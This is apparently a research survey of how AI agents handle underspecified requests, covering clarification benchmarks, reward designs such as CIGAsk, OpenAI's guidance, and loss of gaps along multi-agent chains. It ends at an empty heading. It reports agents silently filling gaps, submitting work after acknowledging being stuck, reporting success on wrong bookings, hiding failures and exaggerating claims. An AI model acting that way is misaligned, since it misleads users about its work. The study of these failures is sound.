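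Late answers sometimes helped agents, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that any kind of answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned a constraint 90% of the way through a task succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. The paper acknowledges this gain in its main text. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped on that benchmark. The clearest case of harm was on MCP-Atlas, where agents that received an input answer at 90% succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 33% for those that received none, a difference of about two cases out of 28.

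The steep decline for goals is also less general than it looks, since it comes from 18 combinations of task and model on one benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still helped a lot 70% of the way through a task, though some of those tasks take a single step, so all five answers arrive at the same moment. On TheAgentCompany, timing had no clear effect because agents solved so few tasks even with the full brief.

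Late answers also waste work. The researchers measured what share of the steps taken before each answer did not appear in runs with the full brief. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, because some of the extra steps were exploration that may have helped the agent later.

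Asking early is therefore a good default, especially about the goal, but agents discover some gaps, including many of those in *HiL-Bench*, only during the work.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any time. In the prompt, they warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
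|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not reported |

GPT-5.2 asked a question in about half of these sessions. The paper describes this as asking too much, but every brief had something missing, so the rate is not obviously excessive. The paper also concludes that the models asked about goals far too late. That criticism would be fair on MCP-Atlas, where answers about the goal lost most of their value early. But the sessions used office tasks from TheAgentCompany, where answers about the goal had no measurable benefit at any point, so they can't show that asking sooner would have helped.

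## Why do models guess, and can training change it?

Researchers blame silent guesses partly on the software around the model and partly on how developers train and test it. These explanations are compatible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

### Proposed causes

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that harnesses and their instructions discourage questions. In *AM-Bench*, the same models made requests far more often in one harness than in the other three. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Codex asked many more questions once its instructions required it to. Neither result involved retraining a model. But the same instructions had much less effect on Claude Code, so wording isn't the only cause.

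Models may also guess because training rewards them for answering. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that developers mainly train models to answer questions and give them little guidance on when to ask them. They don't test this claim directly.

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer queries about financial tables and allowed it to question a simulated user first. When they rewarded only accurate final answers, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous queries. When they also rewarded good decisions about asking, it did so on 76.3%.

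This shows that rewarding good answers may fail to teach a model to ask, even where asking would improve the answers. It doesn't show that the reward taught the model to guess, because the model asked no questions before the reward was introduced, even though the researchers had fine-tuned it on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions. The answer-only reward raised its asking rate slightly. One likely obstacle is that this kind of training can only strengthen behaviour the model tries. If none of its attempts at a query includes a question, training can't reinforce asking, even if a question would have helped.

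Human raters may add to the problem, because developers often train models on people's preferences between two replies. A rater who sees a completed laptop order next to a question about the warranty may prefer the order, because the rater never finds out that the warranty was wrong. In 2025, Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi proposed simulating the next turns of the conversation before deciding which reply was better.

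Deng and colleagues tested a related idea by having a language model rank clarifying questions by quality and relevance, without seeing the user's answers. A model trained on these rankings helped an agent slightly with retail tasks like those in its training, but on airline tasks its questions cut the agent's success rate from 14.3% to 8.0%. So a question can look good and still be unhelpful. The experiment didn't test whether human raters prefer answers over clarifying questions.

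Benchmarks can create a similar incentive. On *UnderSpecBench*, the agent that completed the most tasks also made the most mistakes, so a developer who chose between versions of a model only by how many tasks they completed would favour guessing. But the benchmark results can't show how much this incentive has influenced the models in use.

Models may also guess because they are overconfident. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models state their confidence at each step of shopping, household and website tasks, and found them consistently overconfident. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the task and the prompt. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right will undervalue asking a question. But better estimates would not always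 be enough, because in *HiL-Bench* Claude sometimes acknowledged that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Some guessing is intentional. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in the details of underspecified instructions themselves, while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

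The argument for proceeding without asking is that users get what they want with fewer interruptions. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promotes GPT-5.4 as delivering what the user asked for "with less back and forth". OpenAI adds that the model can show a plan at the start, so the user can correct its course while it works. Such a plan can serve as a list of flagged assumptions if the user reads it in time.

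OpenAI also sets limits on this freedom. Under principles it added in September 2025, an agent may act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which covers the permitted actions and costs. It should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) says that an assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when told to "clean up my desktop".

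An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* had a rule called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists this rule as only a guideline. Guidelines have the lowest authority in the document, below instructions from developers and users, so a company that builds a coding agent could presumably tell it not to ask. OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* again on August 18, 2026. Its summary of the changes doesn't mention clarifying questions, but it mentions some small edits without describing them.

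Like the value-of-information rule, this guidance calls for the agent to consider how much depends on its guess. The agents in *UnderSpecBench*, including one that ran OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini, showed little sign of considering this, since they acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones.

### Rewarding questions by their answers

Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, rewards a model for asking useful questions and for asking only when a query is ambiguous. One ambiguous query in their data is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019.

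1. The model makes five attempts at each query. In each attempt it can ask up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year the user meant.
2. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply and once without it. The question earns a reward based on the difference.
3. At the end of the attempt, the model gets a score for the accuracy of its answer, plus a bonus or penalty for its decision to ask or not.
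4. The training procedure compares the five attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that scored above average.

The reward in the second step is based on the *information gain*:

information gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1. In the paper's example, an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the user repeated the query. The gain from a reply like that would be close to zero. The untrained model then gave the wrong figure, while CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

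The copy has to be frozen because the model's own estimates shift as it learns. When the model in training scored its own questions, it ended up asking about only 23.3% of the ambiguous queries.

The bonus in the third step depends on a label in the training data that marks each query as ambiguous or clear.

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

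Asking about an ambiguous query scores 0.6 more than not asking, while a needless question lowers the score by 0.3. Considering this bonus alone, before the training procedure rescales the scores, asking has the higher expected score whenever the chance that the query is ambiguous is more than one in three.

The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 queries from the PACIFIC dataset. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

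| Version | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, chooses whether to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuned on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Rewarded for the answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
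| Answer and asking bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk (all three rewards) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The untrained model that could choose whether to ask did so more often on clear queries than on ambiguous ones. The asking bonus did the most to correct this. The information-gain reward made the questions more useful, but without the bonus it had little effect on how often the model asked. On queries where the model asked a question, the average answer score was 0.768 with both rewards and 0.700 with the bonus alone. The paper doesn't give the average number of questions per query.

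Each of these results comes from a single training run and depends on the user answering correctly. With a weaker model as the simulated user, CIGAsk asked about only 46.2% of the ambiguous queries, and its answer score fell to 0.677. That simulated user's reply matched its assigned intent in only one of eight cases checked. CIGAsk also has no tools and only answers queries, so these results provide little evidence about agents that buy things or change files.

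### Information gain for agents that use tools

Deng and colleagues apply a similar reward to agents in *τ-Bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They train a small separate model to ask questions on the agent's behalf, without retraining the agent itself. This setup resembles Edwards and Schuster's two-agent system, which relied on prompting.

After each of the agent's tool calls, the second model, called the clarifier, reads the conversation and decides whether anything is missing. If it asks a question, the simulated user replies and the agent continues with that information. The reward measures how much the exchange improves the clarifier's prediction of the user's full goal:

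reward = average log P(goal, with the question and reply) − average log P(goal, without them)

The average is over the tokens in a written description of the goal. If the clarifier asks nothing, the reward is zero.

In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of shoes and pay with a particular gift card. When the clarifier asked her to confirm the exchange, she repeated what she had already said, and the average fell from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of about −0.05. When it instead asked how she wanted to pay, she named the card, and the average rose to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65. Because a question that adds no information can score worse than not asking, the clarifier can learn when not to ask, even if the training data has no labels for ambiguity. But the training does require a record of what each user really wanted.

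The clarifier's own predictions determine its reward, an arrangement that worked badly for CIGAsk. In this case, the reward rose steadily during training, but the researchers did not try a frozen copy for comparison.

The clarifier, based on Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on retail conversations and tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the table, the agent is always Qwen3-8B.

| Clarifier | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
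|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rankings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states everything at the start | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The gains over using no clarifier are about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. Even complete information hardly helped this agent, so it must have failed most tasks for other reasons. Training more clearly reduced the number of questions per task, from 4.2 to 1.3.

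The researchers also paired the trained clarifier with four other agents. The paper reports an average gain of 3.7 percentage points across all five, but its results for the individual agents average 3.4. Weighting every task equally lowers the gain to about 2.6 points, because the gains were larger on the airline tasks, which are fewer. The clarifier averaged 1.2 questions per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 33.3% to 39.7%. With a larger, untrained clarifier it reached 39.6%, but that clarifier asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

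One weakness of this design is that the clarifier can ask only after a tool call. In one case, an airline customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", a limit that could have applied to the upgrade alone or to the whole trip. The agent made the upgrade before the clarifier asked about the budget. On the laptop order, such a clarifier might ask about the warranty only after the order had gone through.

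### Separating two kinds of doubt

Matsnev's method needs no training. It starts from the observation that an agent's confidence may be low because the task is hard or because the request is unclear. A single confidence score can't distinguish the two. If someone asks for "a shirt" without giving a colour or size, the agent should ask. If the request is clear but hundreds of shirts are similar, it should search more carefully.

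The agent therefore gives two scores at every step. Before choosing an action, it rates its uncertainty about the request. A score of 0 means the request includes every necessary detail, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent explains this score in a sentence or two. It then chooses an action and rates its confidence that the action will help. If the uncertainty score is 0.5 or more, the instructions require the agent to ask for clarification. Both scores and their explanations stay in its history for later steps.

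Matsnev tested this on 100 shopping tasks and 100 household tasks, half of them with details removed. An agent that asked about an underspecified task received the full version. The two comparison methods used a single confidence score, and one of them kept the score in the agent's history. The figures below are averages over five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2. Recall is the share of underspecified tasks that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of tasks it asked about that were underspecified. Matsnev recorded only whether the agent asked during a task, not how many times.

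| Tasks | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | One score | 14% | 26% | 0.18 | 10.0% |
| Shopping | One score, kept in history | 19% | 27% | 0.21 | 7.9% |
| Shopping | Two scores | 48% | 45% | 0.46 | 10.3% |
| Household | One score | 34% | 72% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| Household | One score, kept in history | 41% | 71% | 0.50 | 41.1% |
| Household | Two scores | 70% | 71% | 0.68 | 37.3% |

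The agents asked about far more of the underspecified tasks when they gave two scores, but they didn't solve more tasks overall. With DeepSeek-v3.2, success on the household tasks fell from 54.0% to 22.9%. Matsnev found that in some failed runs the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself.

The agents may have asked more because of other instructions in the new prompt, rather than because of the second score. These included instructions to "be meticulous", to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, and to treat arbitrary choices as a warning sign. The comparison prompts only included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous or lacked key details. A fairer test would give the one-score agents the same advice.

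Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to separate the two kinds of doubt, because prompting makes the agent split its reasoning between doing the task and assessing itself. He points to Suri and colleagues, who used their measure of certainty to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy in deciding when to clarify rose from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### Do these methods produce needless questions?

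The main objection to rewarding questions is that a model may learn to ask about everything. Something close to this happened in an early version of Deng and colleagues' training. Their simulated user was so cooperative that it revealed the next part of its goal even when the question was vague, so the clarifier learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. The researchers then switched to a stricter simulated user that answered such questions with "No, that's all."

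After that change, training made the clarifier ask less, perhaps too little. When the clarifier decided whether to ask, the agent's success rate was 17.8%. When the researchers forced it to ask more often, the rate rose from about 15% without questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased. The paper doesn't report how often the clarifier asks when nothing is missing, which would be the most direct test of the objection.

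CIGAsk did undergo that test, and it asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. In PACIFIC, about 16% of queries are ambiguous. Out of 100 queries, the model would therefore ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would be about queries that needed no clarification.

This problem isn't inherent in the method, because Gemma-2-9B, trained with the same rewards, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of the clear ones. Out of 100 queries, that is 13 useful interruptions and about three needless ones. Gemma's answer score was slightly lower than Qwen's (0.774 compared with 0.795), but it would probably be the better assistant for a user who dislikes interruptions.

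The objection is stronger against the two-score method. Because half of Matsnev's tasks were underspecified, an agent that asked about every task would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. The two-score agents had an average F1 of 0.46 on the shopping tasks and 0.68 on the household tasks. On the shopping tasks, their precision was no better than asking at random, though GLM-4.7 did much better than the others, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 83%. Raising the threshold for asking doesn't reliably help. An increase from 0.5 to 0.75 cut GPT-5.1's recall on the household tasks from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek's rose slightly.

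None of these methods takes account of how serious a mistake would be. CIGAsk's penalty for a needless question is the same whatever the subject, and Deng and colleagues' reward includes no penalty for taking up the user's time. An assistant trained this way could learn to ask the manager about the colour of the laptop bags as readily as about the warranty, if her answers were equally informative. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, the agent or its harness would still have to judge whether a question is worth the burden on the user.

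### New tasks, users and models

A model that has learned when to ask in one setting may not ask at the right times in another. The strongest test of this used airline tasks, where the clarifier trained on retail conversations faced different tools and rules. It also worked with agents that were not used in its training.

The evidence for CIGAsk is weaker than the paper's claim that the method "transfers across datasets" might suggest. For two of the three main datasets, the researchers retrained the model with the same settings. They did test the model trained on financial tables, without retraining it, on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had never seen. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, and its answers were about as accurate as the original model's. For example, when asked who had won an Oscar "this month", it replied, "Which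 year are you asking about?" These results suggest that the model doesn't ask too often, but the researchers had no labels showing which questions were ambiguous, so they couldn't measure how many ambiguous questions it answered without asking for clarification.

The two-score method worked without adjustment on five models, though much better on some than on others. CIGAsk also worked on three families of models, after separate training for each, but the largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

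All three studies relied on simulated users or automatic answers. The researchers did at least train the clarifier with a strict simulated user and then go back to a more cooperative one for testing. Neither simulated user resembles a manager who gives a vague answer such as "just the usual one".

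## What happens to a gap as a brief passes between agents?

An agent working alone keeps the original request in its context, so if it guesses wrong, it can still reread an ambiguous phrase like "the usual warranty" and reconsider. In a chain, an agent often sees only the previous agent's brief. If one agent fills a gap without saying that it guessed, every later agent may be unaware of the gap.

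In the laptop order, this takes two hops.

| Brief | What it says about the warranty | What its reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to assistant | "the usual warranty" | Two terms fit, and the old orders may show which one she means |
| Assistant to purchasing agent (first hop) | "the usual warranty" | Two terms fit, but this agent can't open the old orders |
| Purchasing agent to supplier-facing agent (second hop) | "a one-year warranty" | Nothing seems to be missing |

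The purchasing agent guessed one year for the warranty and didn't say it was a guess. The supplier-facing agent therefore can't tell that the manager specified the number of laptops but not the warranty term. *HiL-Bench* and *Ambig-SWE* test how well agents spot gaps, but that skill won't help here because the text no longer contains a gap. The agent could ask whether one year is right, but it has no more reason to question that than the order for 20 laptops.

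Agents that brief others have to fill some gaps, because an orchestrator that passed on every open point would save nobody any work. A correct guess does no harm, but a wrong one looks the same in the next brief, so the receiving agent has no reason to check it unless the first agent labels it as a guess.

### How quickly gaps disappear

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how this adds up over a longer chain. Suppose each agent passes an open point on as open with probability 0.7, and otherwise fills it silently. The point is still visible after one hop with probability 0.7, after two with probability 0.49, and after four with probability

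0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

Each agent would have to pass a gap on as an open question about 84% of the time for it to have an even chance of still being marked as open after four handoffs.

The chance of an error also grows with the number of gaps in a brief. If an agent guesses each of five separate gaps correctly with probability 0.8, it gets all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. It would therefore get at least one gap wrong in about two out of three such briefs.

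Suppose those five gaps enter the four-hop chain, and whichever agent fills a gap is right 80% of the time. Each gap has a 76% chance of being filled along the way, and a 15% chance of being filled with a wrong value (0.76 × 0.2). The chance that the last brief states at least one wrong value as if it were an instruction is about 56%.

No study has measured these probabilities, and the calculation treats every hop and every gap as independent. Agents in a chain often run on the same model, which would tend to overlook the same things each time. In the extreme case, a model might always pass on the same 70% of gaps and fill the other 30%. All the losses would then occur at the first hop, and 70% of gaps would still be visible after the fourth. So the calculation probably exaggerates the effect of adding agents of the same kind, but even in this case later agents would not see the gaps that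 the first one filled.

### When the first agent settles the matter

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *AM-Bench*. They built two small systems with GPT-4o. In the travel system, a planner turns a request into an itinerary, and four booking agents reserve lodging, transport, attractions and so on. In the trading system, a parser turns a request into structured orders, and two execution agents produce the final order forms. Each agent responds only once, and its prompt doesn't mention clarification.

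The researchers gave each system two problematic requests and ran each request three times.

| Request | Problem | What the first agent did | Did the later agents have grounds to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trip from New York to Springfield | Many American cities have that name | Settled on a destination | No |
| A trip to Rhode Island to see the remains of the Colossus of Apollo | The statue stood on the Greek island of Rhodes | Planned a museum visit instead | Yes |
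| Invest $1,000 in "ARK Fund" | ARK runs several funds | Chose a specific fund | Yes |
| A trade order for 100 Apple shares, from someone who owns 500 | Buy or sell? | Wrote an order to buy | No |

A run counted as a failure if an agent that could have noticed the problem went ahead instead of stopping and identifying what was wrong. All 12 runs failed, while GPT-4o on its own raised the problem in all four requests, by the researchers' count.

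The last column matters most for chains. The researchers didn't score the later agents on the Springfield and Apple requests, because what those agents received gave them no reason to ask. The execution agents, for example, received a clear order to buy 100 shares. The user's choice between buying and selling disappeared from the brief after one handoff, while the manager's choice of warranty disappeared after two.

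In the Colossus case, some trace of the problem reached the later agents. The planner wrote in its itinerary that visitors could discover the mystery of the Colossus at a natural history museum in Roger Williams Park. The attraction agent booked entry to the museum and reported success. Someone who checked only the booking would have found a confirmed ticket to a real museum.

The experiment doesn't prove that the chain caused these failures. GPT-4o on its own received only the request, while the planner and parser were also given a role and told to produce a document. Those instructions might suppress questions even in an agent working alone. The deep research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* also rarely asked questions, though they worked alone. A better control would be a single agent that gets the planner's instructions and makes the bookings itself.

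The comparison also overstates how well GPT-4o did on its own. In the answers printed in the paper, it asked a direct question about only two of the four requests, Springfield and the Apple shares. It corrected the mistake about the Colossus and suggested things to do in Rhode Island. For the ARK request, it declined to give personal investment advice and listed several funds without asking which one the user meant. The smaller GPT-4o mini, also on its own, raised the problem in only one of the four cases by the researchers' count, and it placed the Colossus in Bristol, Rhode Island.

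Twelve runs on four requests, with one model from 2024, show that an early agent can turn an unclear request into a clear order without anyone noticing. They can't establish how often agents in a chain fail to ask.

### Is moderate ambiguity the worst kind?

Huang, Jiang and colleagues also report that multi-agent systems do worst when a task is moderately ambiguous. They suggest that agents can follow a clear assignment and adapt to a very open one, but that their efforts conflict when a task is only partly specified.

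The evidence comes from an experiment where an allocator divided a report about a new coffee shop among three workers. The clearest version of the request named three sections, the moderately ambiguous one was for a competitor analysis and pricing ideas based on it, and the most ambiguous was for a general market overview and strategy. GPT-5 scored how much the workers duplicated one another's work on a scale of 1 to 10. The table gives the score for each of the 18 runs.

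| Request | Workers saw only their assignments | Workers also saw the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Clearest | 3, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Moderately ambiguous | 3, 6, 4 | 7, 6, 8 |
| Most ambiguous | 4, 2, 2 | 2, 5, 3 |

The moderately ambiguous request has the highest average duplication score, 5.7 compared with 2.7 and 3.0, but this result is too weak to support a general claim about moderate ambiguity. The average covers six runs of a single request, which the researchers designed to need only two workers. The allocator had three and failed to leave one idle, which could produce the duplication by itself. The pricing ideas also had to build on the competitor analysis, so whoever wrote about prices had a reason to look at competitors again. And the score measures duplicated work, so it doesn't show whether the workers misunderstood what the user wanted.

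Showing every agent the original request is an obvious way to keep gaps visible, but the researchers conclude that it increases duplication (right-hand column). In these runs, almost all of the increase comes from the moderately ambiguous request. For the clearest request, the two columns have the same total.

### Details that nobody asked for

An orchestrator can also introduce a mistake when the user's brief has no gap. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked agents for sets of simple facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. They compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that could search only by sending queries to subagents. Each subagent saw only the orchestrator's query and returned only its final answer.

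One query concerned *The Calamity Club*, which the user had described as a book, but the orchestrator asked its subagent for the release year of the most notable film or short film with that title. The question was precise, and the subagent could not know that the user had said "book". If it found only a novel, it would have some reason to doubt the question, but it would first have to consider that its instructions might be wrong.

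The orchestrators often added this kind of context. This context was especially likely to mislead when the facts were newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The table shows average accuracy across four models and four kinds of fact.

| Setup | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with search | 77% | 75% |
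| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate or answer itself | 74% | 64% |

Forcing orchestrators to delegate lowered scores by nine percentage points on newer facts but hardly at all on older ones. We would expect this if orchestrators fill out their queries from memory, since the additions should be mostly right about older books and often wrong about books missing from the model's training data. The largest drop was GPT-5's on recent growth rates, from 89% with direct search to 35% when it had to delegate.

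Distorted queries account for only part of these losses. The orchestrators also packed several questions into one query and repeated earlier queries in slightly different words. Sometimes they distrusted correct answers. When a subagent reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, one orchestrator decided that the year was 2022.

Subagents also failed to pass information back. An orchestrator told a subagent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated access. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Stojanovska and colleagues tried telling subagents to report such failures, with limited gains. The same problem would arise with the laptop order if the agent dealing with the supplier couldn't find any three-year cover, ordered the laptops with one year's cover and reported only that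 the order had gone through.

### Broken telephone

One simpler explanation is that every retelling loses a little, as in the children's game of telephone. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, describes the experiments behind this comparison. In 2025, Mohamed and colleagues found that information became distorted when language models passed it along chains of translations. Ao and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated work.

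Zeng argues that such collapses aren't inherent to chains. They occurred where each stage had to transform the material, and a chain may behave quite differently if its agents are told to pass everything on faithfully. To test this, Zeng wrote briefs about software migrations, incidents and deliveries, each with 12 facts, such as who was responsible for what, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Six agents in turn rewrote the full brief, each seeing only the previous version. A strong model then answered 12 questions from the final text.

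When the six agents also ran on a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived, whatever the format. Additionally asking the agents at each step to identify the most urgent item and explain why made the messages 24 to 53% longer but had no measurable effect on accuracy.

With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, the chains kept only 61 to 82% of the facts, and the format mattered much more. The best result came from ordinary prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. It kept 96% of the facts after the first rewrite and 82% after the sixth. A fixed JSON form, which sorts the facts under six set headings, kept 80% after the first rewrite but lost little afterwards, ending at about 75%.

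The instruction to be accurate helps, but a weak model can't always follow it. With the strong model, prose written under that instruction kept every fact after six rewrites and used about a quarter fewer tokens than the JSON form.

These results are reassuring about written facts, but they are weaker evidence about gaps, because the briefs were complete and the agents had nothing to decide. If the assistant wrote "warranty term not settled: one year or three", a strong model told to copy everything would probably keep that line. But a purchasing agent has to turn the request into an order, and the order form has a field for the warranty term, so the agent may pick one.

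An advertising experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues shows what can happen when each agent has to produce something new. An "R&D engineer" agent summarised a technical report, an "advertising designer" wrote an advertisement from the summary, and a "product manager" polished the advertisement. The designer and manager did not see the report. GPT-5 then scored the final advertisement against the report from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated), where 4 to 6 means that important limits are missing and 7 to 8 means severe inaccuracies. Across five products with three runs each, the average score per product ranged from 5.67 to 7.33.

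One report said that a phone's 10x digital zoom reduced image quality, and advised against using the phone at the beach or pool. The engineer kept both points. The designer left out the warning about water and wrote that buyers could zoom in without losing quality. The manager improved the wording and kept the false claim.

Across all the advertisements, the researchers counted 61 departures from the reports.

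| Departure | Number |
|---|---|
| Omission | 32 |
| Exaggeration | 24 |
| Misrepresentation | 3 |
| Fabrication | 2 |

Omissions are hardest for a later agent to notice. The manager could in principle have questioned the claim about the zoom, but nothing in the draft showed that a warning about water had ever existed. Missing constraints in *AM-Bench* were invisible for the same reason.

However, writing persuasive copy encourages exaggeration, and the agents weren't told to stay accurate. In the phone example, the damage occurred when one agent wrote the advertisement, not gradually over several retellings. The researchers didn't test having one agent write the advertisement directly from the report, so how much the chain contributed is unknown.

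### Do later agents correct the mistake?

Agents that pass facts on faithfully also pass on false ones. In a second experiment with the small model, Zeng had three agents rewrite a brief, then replaced one responsible person's name with another plausible one. After three more rewrites, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. The change had no detectable effect on the other 11 facts.

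Copying the name was the only sensible thing for those agents to do because, as Zeng points out, nothing else in the brief indicated who the right person was. Similarly, nothing else in the supplier-facing agent's brief indicates that "one-year warranty" is wrong. If the brief also said that the company keeps its laptops for three years, the agent would at least have a reason to question the warranty length.

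Later agents can correct a mistake if they see something that conflicts with it. In one experiment, Huang, Jiang and colleagues had five agents work in turn on a treatment plan. The second agent recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines. The third, which the researchers had prompted to be biased, recommended a worse one. The last two agents rejected the worse plan in all ten runs.

In another ten runs, the prompts for those two agents described the third as highly experienced but warned that authorities can be wrong. This time the two agents adopted the worse plan in every run. In an ordinary chain, the agent that writes the brief also assigns the work, which might give its statements similar weight. Nobody tested that directly, and the experiment used only one kind of case and one chain.

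Even without that deference, a supplier-facing agent is in a harder position than the last two medical agents, because it has only one warranty term and they had two recommendations to compare.

### Handing over unfinished work

Zeng's agents received all their facts at the start. On longer jobs, agents also have to hand over what they have worked out, including what they're still unsure about. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested such handovers with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. One game had two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps showed how to set the dials, but nothing on the screen explained this.

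Liu compared two arrangements. In one, a single agent played a game eight times and kept a full record. In the other, eight agents played once each, and every agent left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. The starting situation changed each time, so only knowledge of the rules was useful to the next player.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight turns, the chain reached the level the single agent reached after about four, and it lost 19 to 48% of what a model gained from having the full record.

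The character limit doesn't explain most of this. The game's designers could state all the rules in 300 characters, and a test model reached the goal in 95.8% of games with their notes, compared with 0.6% without them. Liu then changed one part of the chain at a time.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Each new agent received the full record of earlier games | As good as the single agent |
| Each new agent received a 300-character note, but its writer had read the full record | Recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest |

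The weakest of the three models benefited less from the second change. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the stronger models, notes written from the full record contained 47% of the rules, compared with 24% for ordinary notes. Most of the loss therefore came from summarizing summaries. A rule might become clear only after several games, but each writer had seen just one game and a note. In one chain, the notes filled up with guesses about why earlier games had ended.

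Zeng's finding that strong models lose almost nothing over six rewrites doesn't contradict this, because Zeng's agents only had to copy statements already in the text and had as much space as they needed. Liu's agents had to decide what their evidence meant and which parts to leave out. An unrecognised gap is more like one of Liu's undiscovered rules than one of Zeng's facts, because no agent has written down the question for the next one to copy.

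That also helps to explain why it made little difference when Liu told the writers to keep a structured list of what they had confirmed, what they had ruled out and what was still open. Writers can list only the points they know are open. An assistant that has already read "usual" as "one year" would leave the warranty off the list. If it had noticed the two meanings of "usual", it could list the warranty as open, and Liu's result gives no reason to think that doing so would be useless.

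Liu recommends rewriting each summary of unfinished work from the full record instead of building on the last summary. The games had no principal and no ambiguous request, so applying this advice to briefs is an extrapolation. In the laptop order, the supplier-facing agent would receive the manager's own sentence along with the purchasing agent's instructions. It would then see "the usual warranty" next to "a one-year warranty" and could tell that someone had made a choice.

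## Can an agent ask the agent that briefed it?

Ideally, an agent that finds a gap in its brief would ask the person who wanted the work done. In the laptop order, the supplier-facing agent can ask the manager directly only if its harness allows that. Otherwise it has to ask the purchasing agent, which briefed it but may neither know the answer nor pass the question on.

### What current tools allow

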